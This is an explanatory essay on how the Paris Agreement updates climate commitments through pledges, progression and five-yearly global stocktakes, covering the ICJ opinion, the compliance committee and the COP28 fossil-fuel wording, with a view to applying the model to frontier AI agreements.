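# Stocktakes and rising pledges as a way to update international commitments: the Paris Agreement cycle and its use for AI

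## Reviewing commitments on a schedule or letting them expire

States that make an international commitment also have to decide how they will change it later. A limit on greenhouse gas emissions, missiles or the training of AI models is based on what its drafters know when they write it. Five years later, the technology may be cheaper, the science firmer or one of the governments hostile, and the limit may be far too lax or irrelevant. The difficulty is to replace the old limit without being left, temporarily or permanently, with none.

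Diplomats have two standard ways to keep international commitments up to date. One is to give a commitment a fixed term, so that it lapses on a set date unless the members extend or replace it. The emission targets of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and the caps on US and Russian nuclear arms in the New START treaty both had fixed terms. The other is to make the agreement permanent and renew only its contents, on a schedule. The best-known example is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Its members make pledges, report on them, take stock of their joint progress and pledge again every five years, and each new pledge should go beyond the one before. This sequence is called a ratchet cycle, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction.

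If talks stall, a fixed-term limit expires because it needs a new agreement to continue, while scheduled reviews go on. The Paris Agreement, adopted under the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), sets no end date. Article 14 requires its members to review their progress in 2023 and every five years thereafter "unless otherwise decided", so they would need a new agreement to stop the reviews.

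In November 2026, the UN climate conference in Antalya launched the second five-yearly review on time, as Roychowdhury reported in *Global Stock Take 2 at COP31* (2026). A few days later, in the conference's final hours, the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the presidency's proposed "pact", according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The review did not depend on the pact. This is modest evidence for scheduled reviews, since opening a review commits nobody to anything, but a fixed-term limit due for renewal in Antalya would have needed the kind of consent that the delegates failed to reach.

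Letting commitments expire can still make sense. A deadline focuses attention, and a government may accept a commitment for ten years that it would never accept permanently. A permanent review cycle can also keep producing documents long after it has stopped changing anyone's behaviour.

### The vocabulary of the Paris Agreement

A Party is a state, or the European Union, that has joined a treaty and is therefore bound by it. *10 Years of the Paris Agreement* (2025), a review by the American climate think tank C2ES, counts 195 Parties to the agreement as of November 2025, out of 198 Parties to the UNFCCC.

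Each Party writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), which the United Nations' *What are the NDCs?* defines as a national plan for cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. The treaty's requirements are mostly procedural. A Party must prepare an NDC, submit it, keep one in place and take domestic measures aimed at achieving it, but it has no legal duty to hit the target, as the policy research institute IIED explains in its *Guide to the Paris Agreement* (2021). Article 4 also sets the expectation, known as progression, that each new NDC will go beyond the Party's previous one.

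Every five years, the Parties conduct the global stocktake through the CMA, their yearly meeting at the UN climate conference (COP), which adopts the agreement's decisions. They assess their collective progress towards the agreement's goals, above all holding warming well below 2 °C and trying for 1.5 °C, but do not assess one another's pledges. In *Designing the Global Stocktake*, Milkoreit and Haapala (2017) found no close precedent. The International Monetary Fund, the World Trade Organization and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer all have some form of collective assessment, but each combines it with a review of individual countries, whereas the stocktake is only collective. Each Party also files a biennial transparency report on its emissions and progress, which outside experts check separately from the stocktake.

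The Paris Agreement is a case of pledge and review, in which states set their own commitments and others then examine them, instead of negotiating limits jointly. In *The Paris Agreement and the new logic of international climate politics*, Falkner (2016) recounts how governments negotiated binding rules for over two decades while emissions kept rising, until the 2009 Copenhagen conference, meant to produce a successor to Kyoto, collapsed. Falkner argues that governments changed course because nobody could force a major power into drastic cuts, and national pledges avoided the dispute over who should cut how much. American domestic politics also pushed negotiators toward pledges, according to Milkoreit in *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, and the negotiating community that had rejected pledge and review in 2009 adopted it six years later. The drawback, according to Keohane and Oppenheimer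 (2016) in *Paris*, was that obligations were vague and governments had wide discretion.

This history makes the two designs harder to compare, because Kyoto and Paris differ in two ways at once. Kyoto's targets were temporary and negotiated jointly, while the Paris Agreement is permanent and each country sets its own pledge. If one updates its commitments better, the reason could be whether they expire or who sets the targets. The Montreal Protocol shows that permanence does not require national pledges, since its Parties negotiate limits jointly and can amend them without letting the treaty lapse. Milkoreit and Haapala note that a 2016 amendment set out a new series of reductions with milestones up to 2047. Another agreement could therefore adopt the permanence of Paris without its national pledges, or the reverse.

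### Once round the cycle

The idea of a five-year cycle came from a seminar in Oxford in August 2014, where senior negotiators from developing countries worked out what they called a dynamic contribution cycle. Brazil submitted it to the UN talks that November. Müller reprints Brazil's reasons in *A Dynamic Ambition Mechanism for the Paris Agreement* (2016), and they address a very similar problem to that of keeping a commitment while changing it. Brazil wanted both to avoid "locking in" pledges for the long term and to keep each new round from turning into "renegotiations and political bargain".

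The proposed remedy was for each Party, towards the end of every five-year term, to fix its pledge for the next term and announce an intended pledge for the term after that. Other Parties would then have time to examine the intended pledge before it became final, and investors would always see about ten years of policy ahead. The Paris conference adopted the main elements but, as Müller pointed out, divided them between countries whose first pledges ran to 2025 and those whose first pledges ran to 2030.

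Articles 4 and 14 of the agreement, with the decision that the conference adopted alongside it, yield this calendar:

| Year | Pledges | Collective review |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | First round, drafted before the Paris conference | |
| 2018 | | Trial run, the "facilitative dialogue" |
| 2020 | Second round, new or updated pledges (many came in 2021) | |
| 2023 | | First global stocktake ends |
| 2025 | Third round, with targets for 2035 | |
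| 2028 | | Second global stocktake ends |
| 2030 | Fourth round | |
| 2033 | | Third global stocktake ends |

The first round of pledges was meant to be provisional. Governments submitted "intended" contributions, and when a country joined the agreement, its intended contribution became its first NDC unless it chose otherwise. According to Climate Home News' *What is the global stocktake of climate action*, it was clear from the start that these pledges together would fall short of the goals the same governments set in Paris. Later rounds are meant to close that gap.

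A stocktake takes about two years, and the table gives the year it finishes. The first ran from 2021 to 2023. The second began in November 2026 and will end in November 2028, according to the timetable in UNFCCC's *The second global stocktake*. Under that timetable, written submissions are due by the end of February 2027 and the technical assessment starts that June.

The stocktake comes two years before the pledges so that, according to IIED, governments can use its findings while they are still preparing their new NDCs at home. Müller's account of domestic politics suggests why it would be worse to collect the pledges first and then assess them. In many countries, a cabinet or parliament has approved the target by the time the government publishes it, and revising it after that is almost impossible. Advice that arrives a month after publication would therefore go unused for five years.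 The rules also require each Party to explain in its new NDC how the stocktake informed it.

In practice the interval is shorter than two years, because Parties are to submit their NDCs nine to twelve months before the relevant CMA so that the secretariat can add them up in a synthesis report. The first stocktake ended in December 2023 and the next NDCs were due on 10 February 2025, which left ministries about fourteen months to model options, consult industry and obtain political approval. Only thirteen of the 195 Parties met the deadline, according to C2ES's *Will nationally determined contributions deliver on the first global stocktake* (2025). The COP31 Presidency's *Draft text* (2026) records that 163 had submitted NDCs by 9 November 2026.

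A government that files its new NDC a year late still has a pledge in force, because each new pledge is due about five years before the old one ends. The treaty has no end date, but individual NDCs do. The pledges of 2020 and 2021 had 2030 as their target year, and UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) notes that the CMA encouraged Parties to choose 2035 for the pledges of 2025. If the old pledges had expired on the filing deadline of 10 February 2025, 182 Parties would have been left without a commitment, although some governments might have hurried to avoid this. The overlap protects the cycle from delay, but it also gives governments less reason to file on time.

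The calendar also delays evidence about results. In 2023 the Parties could add up their pledges, but none had yet reached its target year. Müller calculated in 2016 that the 2028 stocktake would be the first at which the Parties could review completed pledges, those for 2025, while the pledges for 2030 would still be in progress. By then, thirteen years will have passed since the first pledges.

### What "smoothly" means, and the question for AI

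Any detailed commitment on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is likely to become outdated quickly. The promises that states and companies have made so far will need revising, and so will any treaty that follows. Could a ratchet cycle update such commitments more smoothly than letting them expire and renegotiating them?

For this comparison, an update is smooth if it leaves no gap in coverage, requires no full renegotiation and causes no members to leave the agreement. Readers can check each condition against the record.

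A gap in coverage is any period, measurable in days, between the end of an old commitment and the start of its successor. Overlapping end dates like those under the Paris Agreement guard against such gaps. A fixed-term agreement could in principle do the same if its Parties negotiated the successor early enough.

In a full renegotiation, changing one commitment reopens all the others. Under Article 4 of the Paris Agreement, a Party may strengthen its own NDC at any time without anyone's consent. Where limits are joint, each Party's figure is part of a bargain, so a Party that wants to change its own can expect the others to ask for something in return. The difference is one of degree, because the Paris Parties still bargain at every conference, especially over finance, but a deadlock there does not cancel their pledges.

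Making a treaty permanent helps least with preventing the loss of members. Article 28 lets a Party withdraw from the Paris Agreement once it has been in the agreement for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after it gives notice. A state can leave a fixed-term commitment by letting it expire, but to leave the Paris Agreement it has to announce its withdrawal publicly. Only some governments will mind that. A Party can also remain a member and stop submitting pledges, so a count of members alone would overstate how well the cycle is working.

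All three conditions concern the move from one commitment to the next, not the quality of the commitments. If every Party renewed a trivial pledge on time every five years and none ever left, the updating would be smooth but the agreement would be nearly worthless. This risk is greater with pledge and review than with joint limits, because each state decides how demanding its own pledge is. A ratchet cycle for frontier AI would therefore have to do more than outlast a treaty with an end date. Its pledges would also have to rise in response to what the reviews found.

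## National pledges and the rule that each must exceed the last

The Paris Agreement relies on a single sentence to make pledges rise. Under Article 4.3, each new NDC "will represent a progression beyond the Party's then current nationally determined contribution" and reflect the Party's "highest possible ambition". The paragraphs around it are mostly about procedure. Their verbs differ, and in a treaty the verb goes a long way towards deciding whether a sentence creates a duty. The official text on the UNFCCC website has these:

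| Paragraph | Verb | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2, first sentence | shall | Prepare, communicate and maintain successive NDCs |
| 4.2, second sentence | shall | Pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving them |
| 4.3 | will | Progression and highest possible ambition |
| 4.4 | should | Developed countries take the lead with absolute, economy-wide cuts |
| 4.8 | shall | Provide the information needed to understand the NDC |
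| 4.9 | shall | Communicate an NDC every five years |
| 4.11 | may | Adjust an existing NDC to make it more ambitious, at any time |
| 4.13 | shall | Account for the NDC |

### Duties to file and duties to try

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on states' obligations on climate change. It treated filing an NDC as an obligation of result, so a Party that files nothing is in breach even if it tried. It treated taking domestic measures as an obligation of conduct, so a Party is in breach if it makes too little effort, but not if it misses its target despite a proper effort.

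The Court set a high standard for proper effort. A government must take measures "reasonably capable of achieving" its own NDC. These may include legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, and the duty extends to the activities of private companies. Missing the target would at most be evidence of a breach, but a government that promised a large cut and passed no laws to achieve it could be in breach years before the target date.

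Any check on progression depends on the information Parties must provide with their NDCs. In December 2018 the Parties agreed what has to accompany an NDC from the second round on, and C2ES's *Features and Normative Requirements for Nationally Determined Contributions* reproduces the list. A Party must give its base year, its target in numbers, the start and end dates, the gases and sectors it includes and the methods behind its figures. If a pledge consists of policies without a numerical target, the Party may provide "other relevant information" instead. The Party must also explain why it considers its pledge fair and ambitious, and how it has dealt with progression. Article 4 does not appoint anyone to judge these explanations.

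Article 4.11 lets a Party strengthen its NDC between rounds but does not expressly permit or forbid weakening it. In practice, the right to strengthen may not add much. Müller (2016), in *From Contribution Framework to Ambition Mechanism*, argued that it is not a mechanism for raising ambition at all, because governments need an occasion to persuade themselves and each other that their pledges are too small. They have to add up the pledges, compare the total with what the science requires and then revise them together. The pledges must be for the same year for the total to be meaningful. Müller sketched a calendar in which the secretariat would be adding up pledges for 2030, 2035 and 2040 at once, and no one could have said how to divide the missing effort among the three dates. The common 2035 target year that the CMA later encouraged removes much of this difficulty, but a Party that raises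 its pledge alone between rounds still has no assurance that others will follow.

### "Will", "shall" and the Court's reading

The drafters' choice of "will" suggests some reluctance to make progression a duty. They used "shall", the word for a duty, in paragraphs before and after the progression clause, and "should" one paragraph later, where they asked developed countries to take the lead. "Will" falls somewhere between the two, and governments that disagreed about whether progression was a duty could all sign it.

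Some governments argued before the Court that Article 4.3 merely encourages Parties to strengthen their pledges. The Court disagreed, reading "will" as prescriptive in that it expresses an expectation about what Parties put into their pledges. It concluded that a Party's NDCs "must become more demanding over time". That is much stronger than an expectation, and the Court did not specify how much more demanding each new pledge has to be. A Party that raised its target from 30% to 30.1% would have progressed. If anything in Article 4.3 forces a larger increase, it is the requirement that each pledge reflect the Party's highest possible ambition.

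The Court concluded that Parties have "limited" discretion over the content of their NDCs, although several governments had told it that the content was a matter for each Party alone. It noted that Article 4.2 neither lists what an NDC must contain nor gives Parties unlimited freedom, so it looked at the surrounding provisions. Article 3 calls for "ambitious efforts" directed at the agreement's purpose, and Article 4.9 ties each pledge to the findings of the stocktake. The duties to explain and account for a pledge would be pointless if a Party could promise whatever it liked. Each Party must do its utmost, by a standard of diligence that is stringent but varies with its past emissions, level of development and circumstances.

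The Court also found that the goal itself had become stricter since 2015. In 2021 and 2023 the CMA adopted decisions that emphasised 1.5 °C rather than 2 °C. The Court treated these decisions as agreements on how to interpret the treaty, which made 1.5 °C the primary goal. The Parties had therefore tightened a permanent treaty through ordinary conference decisions, without amendment or ratification, though some may not have realised it at the time.

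The Court's requirement for the pledges is harder to apply. All NDCs "when taken together" must be capable of achieving the temperature goal, and they currently are not. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), a yearly assessment by independent analysts, projects 2.6 °C of warming by 2100 if governments meet all their targets for 2030 and 2035. But a collective shortfall does not show which governments caused it. Each can maintain that its own pledge was sufficient and the others' were not, and there is no agreed formula for dividing up the work. Bansard, who leads the team of the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on UN environmental talks, likewise concluded from the opinion that individual NDCs cannot be assessed until someone turns the principle of differing responsibilities into something usable.

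An advisory opinion does not bind governments as a judgment binds the parties to a lawsuit, but it makes it harder for a government to argue in any court that its pledge is solely its own concern. The Court also stated that breaching either kind of obligation can make a state legally responsible. A missing NDC would be fairly simple to prove. Proving that a pledge fell short of a country's highest possible ambition would require evidence of what the country could have done, and its government is usually both the best placed to provide that evidence and the least willing to do so.

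### A stronger pledge with rising emissions

Even the modest question of whether a pledge goes beyond the last one can be difficult to answer. Suppose a Party's first NDC promised to cut emissions per unit of GDP by 15% over five years, and its second promises a 20% cut over the next five. The second pledge is plainly the stronger one. During those next five years, the economy grows by 5% a year, so that GDP ends up at 1.05⁵, or about 1.276 times its starting level. Each unit of GDP now produces 0.80 times the emissions it did before. Total emissions are therefore

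1.276 × 0.80 ≈ 1.021

times what they were. They have risen by about 2%, and the Party has kept its promise in full.

The stronger pledge still helped, because with a 15% cut and the same growth, emissions would have risen by about 8.5%. To keep them level, the Party would have needed a cut of about 21.6%, but that figure depends on growth, which nobody knows when the Party files its pledge. With growth of 3% a year, the 20% cut would have lowered emissions by about 7%. If the economy had grown by 3% a year under the first, weaker pledge and 5% a year under the second, emissions would have fallen slightly under the first and risen under the second.

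The base year can matter even more. In the example, each cut is measured from the level at the start of its own five-year period. If the Party measured both cuts from the same original year, emissions per unit of GDP would only have to fall from 85% to 80% of the original level during the second period, a reduction of about 6%. At 5% growth, total emissions would then rise by about 20%. The headline figures are 15% and then 20% in both versions, so readers can tell which one the Party means only from the accompanying information.

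An intensity target, which limits emissions per unit of economic output, has a legitimate use because it lets a poor country pledge cleaner growth without promising to grow less. Article 4.4 encourages but does not require developing countries to move over time to targets for the whole economy. Absolute targets also have a weakness, since a country can meet them because of a recession, without any climate policy. Progression is hard to judge when a Party switches from one kind of target to another. Whether an absolute cap goes beyond an earlier intensity target depends on a growth forecast, and a finance ministry can usually produce a forecast that supports the answer it wants.

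Changes in coverage also make it hard to tell whether a new pledge exceeds the last. Of the NDCs in force in mid-2024, 44% covered all greenhouse gases and 66% covered all sectors, according to C2ES. Suppose a government adds methane to a pledge that covered only carbon dioxide, and lowers the headline cut from 30% to 28%. The new pledge could be much tougher or somewhat weaker, depending on how much methane the country emits and how cheaply it can cut those emissions. Some NDCs are also partly conditional on foreign money, so a Party could raise the conditional part and leave the rest unchanged. Least developed countries and small island states may file strategies and plans with no emissions target.

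The rule also compares each new pledge with the last pledge, not with the cuts a country achieved. A country that promised a 20% cut and, thanks to cheap solar power, achieved 30% could next promise 25%. This would count as progression even though it would allow emissions to rise. When a target would allow more emissions than Climate Action Tracker already expects under current policies, the tracker uses the expected emissions instead. The requirement of highest possible ambition ought to exclude the 25% pledge, but the progression rule alone does not, which is one reason a cautious government may start low.

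No official body checks whether an individual Party's new pledge goes beyond its last one. The experts who review the biennial transparency reports under Article 13 consider whether a Party is implementing and achieving its NDC, and the stocktake assesses only collective progress. The treaty leaves the comparison of successive pledges to national governments, such as those of France and Indonesia, and to any researchers willing to convert the targets into tonnes of emissions.

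### The quarrel over "features"

Common rules on what a pledge should look like would have removed some of these difficulties. The Paris conference asked negotiators to write guidance on the "features" of NDCs, but no decision has ever defined that word. According to C2ES, several rounds of talks failed and the Parties postponed the matter until 2024. C2ES suggested options for that year, including encouraging absolute targets, agreeing on common metrics and clarifying how Parties should draft the conditional parts of their pledges. In 2024 the Parties postponed the matter again, to the November 2026 conference in Antalya.

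Chatterjee (2026), in *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions*, reported on the talks on these features for the Third World Network, an advocacy group sympathetic to developing countries. The EU, the UK, Canada and several other rich countries wanted future NDCs to be quantifiable and comparable. So did the alliance of small island states and the group of least developed countries, so the split was not simply between rich and poor. India, Egypt, the African Group, the Arab Group and China, which spoke for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, saw no need for new features and wanted to close the agenda item for good.

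China's delegation called comparison of NDCs "intrusive" and said they were not meant to be added up. That position is hard to reconcile with the stocktake, because the Parties cannot judge their collective progress without a total. China had a stronger case when it objected to comparison that ignores differences in responsibility, since the treaty mentions those differences in the same sentence as progression. Its bloc also rejected attempts to bring in the Court's opinion, which it thought went far beyond the Paris Agreement.

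Supporters of common features have to answer an objection from Egypt's delegate, that a Party can file a pledge with the most elaborate features imaginable and "still have no ambition". The intensity example partly supports this, because a 20% cut in intensity is perfectly quantifiable and emissions still rise. Comparable pledges would make weak ones easier to spot but would not oblige anyone to strengthen them. Egypt added that nobody has defined what an NDC in line with 1.5 °C would be, and that a definition would require working out each country's fair share from its historical responsibility. Bansard had identified the same gap in the Court's test, but Egypt used it as a reason to leave the rules unchanged.

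After four rounds of consultations, the two officials in charge of the talks proposed only to continue them the following year. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that parties failed to reach consensus even on this, so the item moved automatically to the next session's agenda under Rule 16 of the draft rules of procedure. Parties are also due to review the 2018 list of required information in 2027, which will give supporters of comparable pledges another chance. The failure did not interrupt the pledge cycle, but it leaves governments on course to write their 2030 pledges much as they wrote the last ones, with whatever kinds of target suit them.

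### A committee that writes letters

Article 15 establishes a committee to promote compliance and requires it to be "transparent, non-adversarial and non-punitive". The committee cannot fine a Party or suspend its rights. According to C2ES, it can take up a case when a Party refers itself, when a Party has failed to file a required document or take part in a required review, when a Party's reports contain significant and persistent inconsistencies (if that Party consents), or when a problem is systemic. These grounds do not include submitting a weak NDC, or one weaker than its predecessor, so the committee can check that a Party has submitted a pledge but has no mandate to assess whether it exceeds the last one.

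The compliance committee's first real test came in 2025, when most Parties missed the deadline for new NDCs and many had not filed their first transparency reports. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* records that the committee opened 208 cases that year. By C2ES's count, it contacted 171 Parties about their NDCs, and it followed up with letters, reminders and consultations. The committee's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) shows that 149 of the 194 Parties had filed new NDCs by 10 July 2026. The COP 31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft conference decision, put the number at 167 by 18 November.

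It is unclear how many of these would have arrived without the letters. Governments also had two climate conferences to attend in that time, where a missing pledge is embarrassing, and some were finishing work that had run late. The letters probably helped most where a small ministry had lost track of the deadline or lacked the staff to meet it. They had less effect on the twelve Parties that still owed an NDC, a report or both in July 2026 and had never replied to the committee. The committee's members could not agree on whether to name these twelve publicly, so they decided to invite them to a consultation and return to the question at the next meeting. Naming them would rebuke them but add little information, because anyone can already check the public NDC registry to see who has not filed a pledge.

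The same report shows that only one Party went without a current pledge, and only briefly. The committee considers a Party to have "maintained" an NDC if the registry holds one whose time frame covers the date of the meeting. In March 2026 the committee opened a case against the one Party that had none. That Party then filed a new NDC, and in July all 194 Parties met this test, including the 45 that were late with their new pledges. The overlap between rounds had prevented a gap in coverage for every other Party.

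### The American exit

Because any government may leave under Article 28, the non-punitive rules have to give governments a reason to stay. The United States has left twice. It withdrew under the first Trump administration and rejoined on 19 February 2021, with a target of cutting emissions by 50 to 52% below 2005 levels by 2030, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. A Party must wait three years after joining before it can give notice. That period ended in February 2024, so the government could give notice immediately when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the formal notice to the other Parties, dates the American notification to 27 January 2025 and the withdrawal to 27 January 2026.

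Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American NDC and net-zero target from the world's pledges adds 0.06 to 0.07 °C to projected warming in 2100. This is small compared with the 2.1 °C of total warming it projects if governments meet all their near-term and binding long-term targets, but it accounts for most of the 0.1 °C by which that projection worsened in 2025. The estimate covers only the loss of the pledges, not the change in actual American emissions, which depend on policies that a government can reverse with or without leaving a treaty. It also excludes any effect on other governments, some of which may find it easier to pledge less when the largest economy has pledged nothing. That effect could be larger than the direct one or close to zero, and I know of no way to estimate it from a projection of this kind.

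In February 2026 the United States also gave notice that it was leaving the UNFCCC, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Only Parties to the UNFCCC may join the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to re-enter both, which makes a return harder than it was in 2021.

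A returning country could also start again from a lower level. Article 4.3 measures progression against a Party's "then current" NDC, and on a literal reading a state that has left no longer has one. The United States did not do this when it rejoined in 2021, and the Court's demand for the highest possible ambition would also apply to a new pledge. In July 2026 PAICC complained that the registry still labelled as "active" some NDCs of countries that were no longer Parties or had not yet become Parties.

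## How the first global stocktake worked, 2021 to 2023

No official body compares a Party's new pledge with its last one, so most of the official pressure to pledge more has to come from the global stocktake. Article 14 of the Paris Agreement gives the stocktake little force. The CMA must assess collective progress "in the light of equity and the best available science". The outcome "shall inform Parties" when they revise and strengthen what they do, but each Party decides for itself how to do so. The CMA repeats this treaty text in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2024).

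A government that studies the stocktake's findings and leaves its plans unchanged has arguably complied with Article 14, because "shall", which normally creates a duty, has the outcome of the stocktake as its subject there, not the Party. Summaries often make the link between the stocktake and new pledges sound firmer. Carbon Brief's *COP28* (2023), for instance, describes the stocktake as part of a mechanism by which countries "must regularly ramp up climate action". Any duty to raise pledges comes from Article 4.3 and would exist without the stocktake. Article 14 adds a date by which governments must jointly review their collective progress.

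The Parties settled the details of the stocktake in December 2018, in decision 19/CMA.1. They divided it into a collection of information, a technical assessment and a political "consideration of outputs", and put two co-facilitators in charge of the technical discussions. They also decided that its outputs would address collective progress, without focusing on any individual Party or prescribing policies.

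### Collecting and discussing the evidence

The collection of information began in November 2021. *Workshop to develop elements for the Consideration of Outputs component* (Winkler and Akhtar, 2023) lists the inputs as governments' own reports, submissions from Parties and outside organisations, summaries by the UN climate secretariat, and the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. By the end, 137 organisations that were not Parties had reported what they were doing about climate change.

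The technical assessment overlapped with this. Co-facilitators Harald Winkler of South Africa and Farhan Akhtar of the United States ran three meetings alongside the regular UN climate sessions in June 2022, November 2022 and June 2023. Participants started with what they knew about the gaps, moved on to ways of closing them and finished with next steps. The third meeting took 65 hours, according to UNFCCC's *Summary report following the third meeting of the technical dialogue* (2023). Government delegates sat at round tables with scientists and people from companies, cities and campaign groups. Better Climate Governance (2024), which draws on observation of all three meetings and conversations with a dozen people involved, noted that the instructions called for a flexible, learning-by-doing approach.

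The co-facilitators of these meetings wrote the final report themselves, with help from the secretariat. Because governments did not have to agree on the text, the report could include conclusions that some of them opposed. This is probably the most important feature of the technical phase. If delegates had negotiated the report line by line, the later argument in Dubai would have started a year or more earlier, and the report might have included little about fossil fuels.

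Winkler and Akhtar submitted their synthesis report, UNFCCC's *Technical dialogue of the first global stocktake* (2023), in September 2023. It has seventeen key findings: three on the general context, five on cutting emissions, five on adapting to climate change and dealing with the damage, and four on finance, technology and skills. They estimated that if governments kept their pledges, emissions in 2030 would be 20.3 to 23.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent above the average of modelled pathways that limit warming to 1.5 °C. Carbon dioxide equivalent measures each greenhouse gas by the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect. This "emissions gap" does not include the "implementation gap" between the pledges and the policies in place.

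The report also noted that forecasts of warming had fallen. In 2010, analysts expected 3.7 to 4.8 °C by 2100. The forecast was 3.0 to 3.2 °C after the first pledges in 2015, and 2.4 to 2.6 °C after the announcements of late 2022. The co-facilitators credited the Paris Agreement for the pledges that lowered the forecasts. The figures alone cannot establish that, because they come from different studies with different methods, and because wind and solar power became much cheaper over the same years, partly for reasons unrelated to the treaty. They are better evidence that the pledges were improving but still far from the goal.

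### From findings to negotiated text

In October 2023, during the political phase, delegates at a workshop in Abu Dhabi discussed whether the stocktake should end in a CMA decision, perhaps with a separate declaration and a technical annex, according to UNFCCC's record of the meeting. A declaration could have gone ahead with the support of only the willing governments. A CMA decision needs consensus because governments have never adopted a voting rule for the UN climate talks, after OPEC members blocked one in the 1990s, according to Carbon Brief. The Parties therefore had to turn a report by two people into a text that none of nearly 200 governments would block.

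When the talks opened in Dubai on 30 November, developed countries wanted to base the text on the synthesis report, while most developing countries preferred to start from the Parties' own submissions because the process was meant to be "Party-driven", the Third World Network reported. No government had approved the synthesis report, so building on it would have favoured conclusions that some governments opposed.

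Two officials, Joseph Teo of Singapore and Alison Campbell of the UK, drafted the text under their own authority during the first week. The Parties could comment on the wording but not negotiate it directly, which the Third World Network (2023) complained about. The first version was a twelve-page list of everyone's ideas. The second was twice as long, and the third contained 159 options. On 6 December the committees that prepare CMA decisions passed on the second version, warning that it was "not an agreed text" (UNFCCC, 2023). Ministers from Denmark and South Africa then took over, and most of the bargaining moved to private meetings.

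Delegates agreed much more easily on the problem than on how to respond. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 30 November* (2023) describes broad agreement that the Paris Agreement had slowed the growth of emissions and that current policies were inadequate. In the final decision, the CMA noted "with concern" that the pledges would reduce emissions by an average of 2% between 2019 and 2030, and recognised that a 1.5 °C pathway needs a 43% cut. Together, these percentages show how far the pledges fall short, although the decision's section on emissions omits the co-facilitators' figure in billions of tonnes.

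The CMA dropped or softened some of the draft's less flattering details before adopting the final text. The draft of 5 December, UNFCCC's *Matters relating to the global stocktake under the Paris Agreement* (2023), gave two estimates for 2030. Emissions would be 5.3% below 2019 levels if governments carried out every pledge, including those that depend on foreign money, and 1.4% above them if they carried out only the unconditional ones. The CMA kept the first estimate and dropped the second. One option in the draft also recognised that a 1.5 °C limit "requires" global emissions to peak before 2025. The adopted version says that emissions "are projected to peak" by then in modelled pathways, and adds that this does not mean a peak in every country. That addition is fair, since the models describe the world as a whole, but it also relieved each government of having to consider its own peak.

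### The fossil fuel wording, draft by draft

The argument over fossil fuels shows most clearly what happens to a technical finding when governments have to endorse it. The co-facilitators called the phase-out of unabated fossil fuels, meaning those burned without capturing most of the resulting emissions, "indispensable" to a just energy transition. Over the next three months the wording went through these versions:

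| Date in 2023 | Text | Wording on fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Synthesis report | "phasing out all unabated fossil fuels" |
| 1 December | Co-chairs' list of ideas | "phase down/out fossil fuels" |
| 5 December | Co-chairs' second draft | A choice between "an orderly and just phase out", efforts to phase out unabated fossil fuels, and no text |
| 8 December | Third draft | Four versions of a phase-out, or no text |
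| 11 December | President's draft | Actions that "could include" reducing "both consumption and production" |
| 13 December | Adopted decision | "Transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems" |

A fossil fuel phase-out seemed to gain support during the first week of the summit. Carbon Brief reported that at least 127 countries backed one, and on 6 December the head of OPEC wrote to its members urging them to reject any formula "that targets energy ie fossil fuels rather than emissions". The Hill's *Draft climate summit document floats fossil fuel phaseout* (2023) noted that the draft of 8 December did not include a gradual "phase-down" among its options. The draft was a poor guide to what governments would accept, because the only option it gave opponents of a phase-out was "no text".

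Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters were the most prominent opponents of a fossil fuel phase-out, but China and India, in the group of Like-Minded Developing Countries, also objected. The opponents argued in part that the stocktake had no mandate to set targets for particular sectors. The 2018 rules gave them some support, because the stocktake is not supposed to prescribe policy, and calling for a phase-out clearly does. Supporters could reply that Article 14 requires the CMA to use the best available science, and that a stocktake that avoided the main cause of climate change would be a poor assessment. The two requirements conflict here, and the rules do not settle which should prevail.

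On 11 December the conference president, Sultan Al Jaber, who also ran the Emirati state oil company, issued his own draft, UNFCCC's *First global stocktake under the Paris Agreement* (2023). It dropped the fossil fuel phase-out. Sources told the Third World Network that the ministers' private consultations had helped shape it. The draft called on Parties to take actions that "could include" a list of measures, so a government could do none of them and still be consistent with the text. Eamon Ryan, who negotiated for the EU, said "that one word 'could' just kills everything". The EU, the United States and the small island states rejected the draft.

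The final wording came out early on 13 December, after what the German climate envoy called twelve hours of shuttle diplomacy. It replaced "could include" with a firmer call to "contribute to" global efforts, and it was the first time a UN climate conference had addressed all fossil fuels in a decision. The text no longer mentioned producing them. It also dropped the word "unabated", which the co-facilitators had used, so in this respect the decision is broader than their finding. A phase-out of unabated fossil fuels would exempt a power station that captures its emissions, but a transition away from fossil fuels covers it.

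In most other respects the decision is weaker. Unlike a phase-out, a transition away from fossil fuels could leave a good deal of them in use indefinitely, and the only date given is 2050, for net zero emissions. The phrase "in energy systems" leaves out oil and gas used as raw materials for plastics and chemicals, although energy accounts for more than 80% of oil and gas use. The list of global efforts also includes carbon capture. In a separate paragraph that Russia had pushed for, the CMA recognised that "transitional fuels" can play a role. The term is widely understood to mean natural gas, so gas exporters can cite the decision with nearly as much justification as solar panel manufacturers.

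It is hard to say how much the technical phase contributed to this result. Many governments had wanted language on fossil fuels a year earlier in Egypt, before the synthesis report, and failed to get it. The International Energy Agency (IEA) was also campaigning for a decline in fossil fuel use, and the host, which had oil interests, had reasons to want an agreement that would answer its critics. But unlike the conference in Egypt, the one in Dubai had to respond to a published finding that the world was off track. That finding made it harder to defend an agreement that did not mention fossil fuels, though it did not determine the wording.

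### What the Parties asked of themselves

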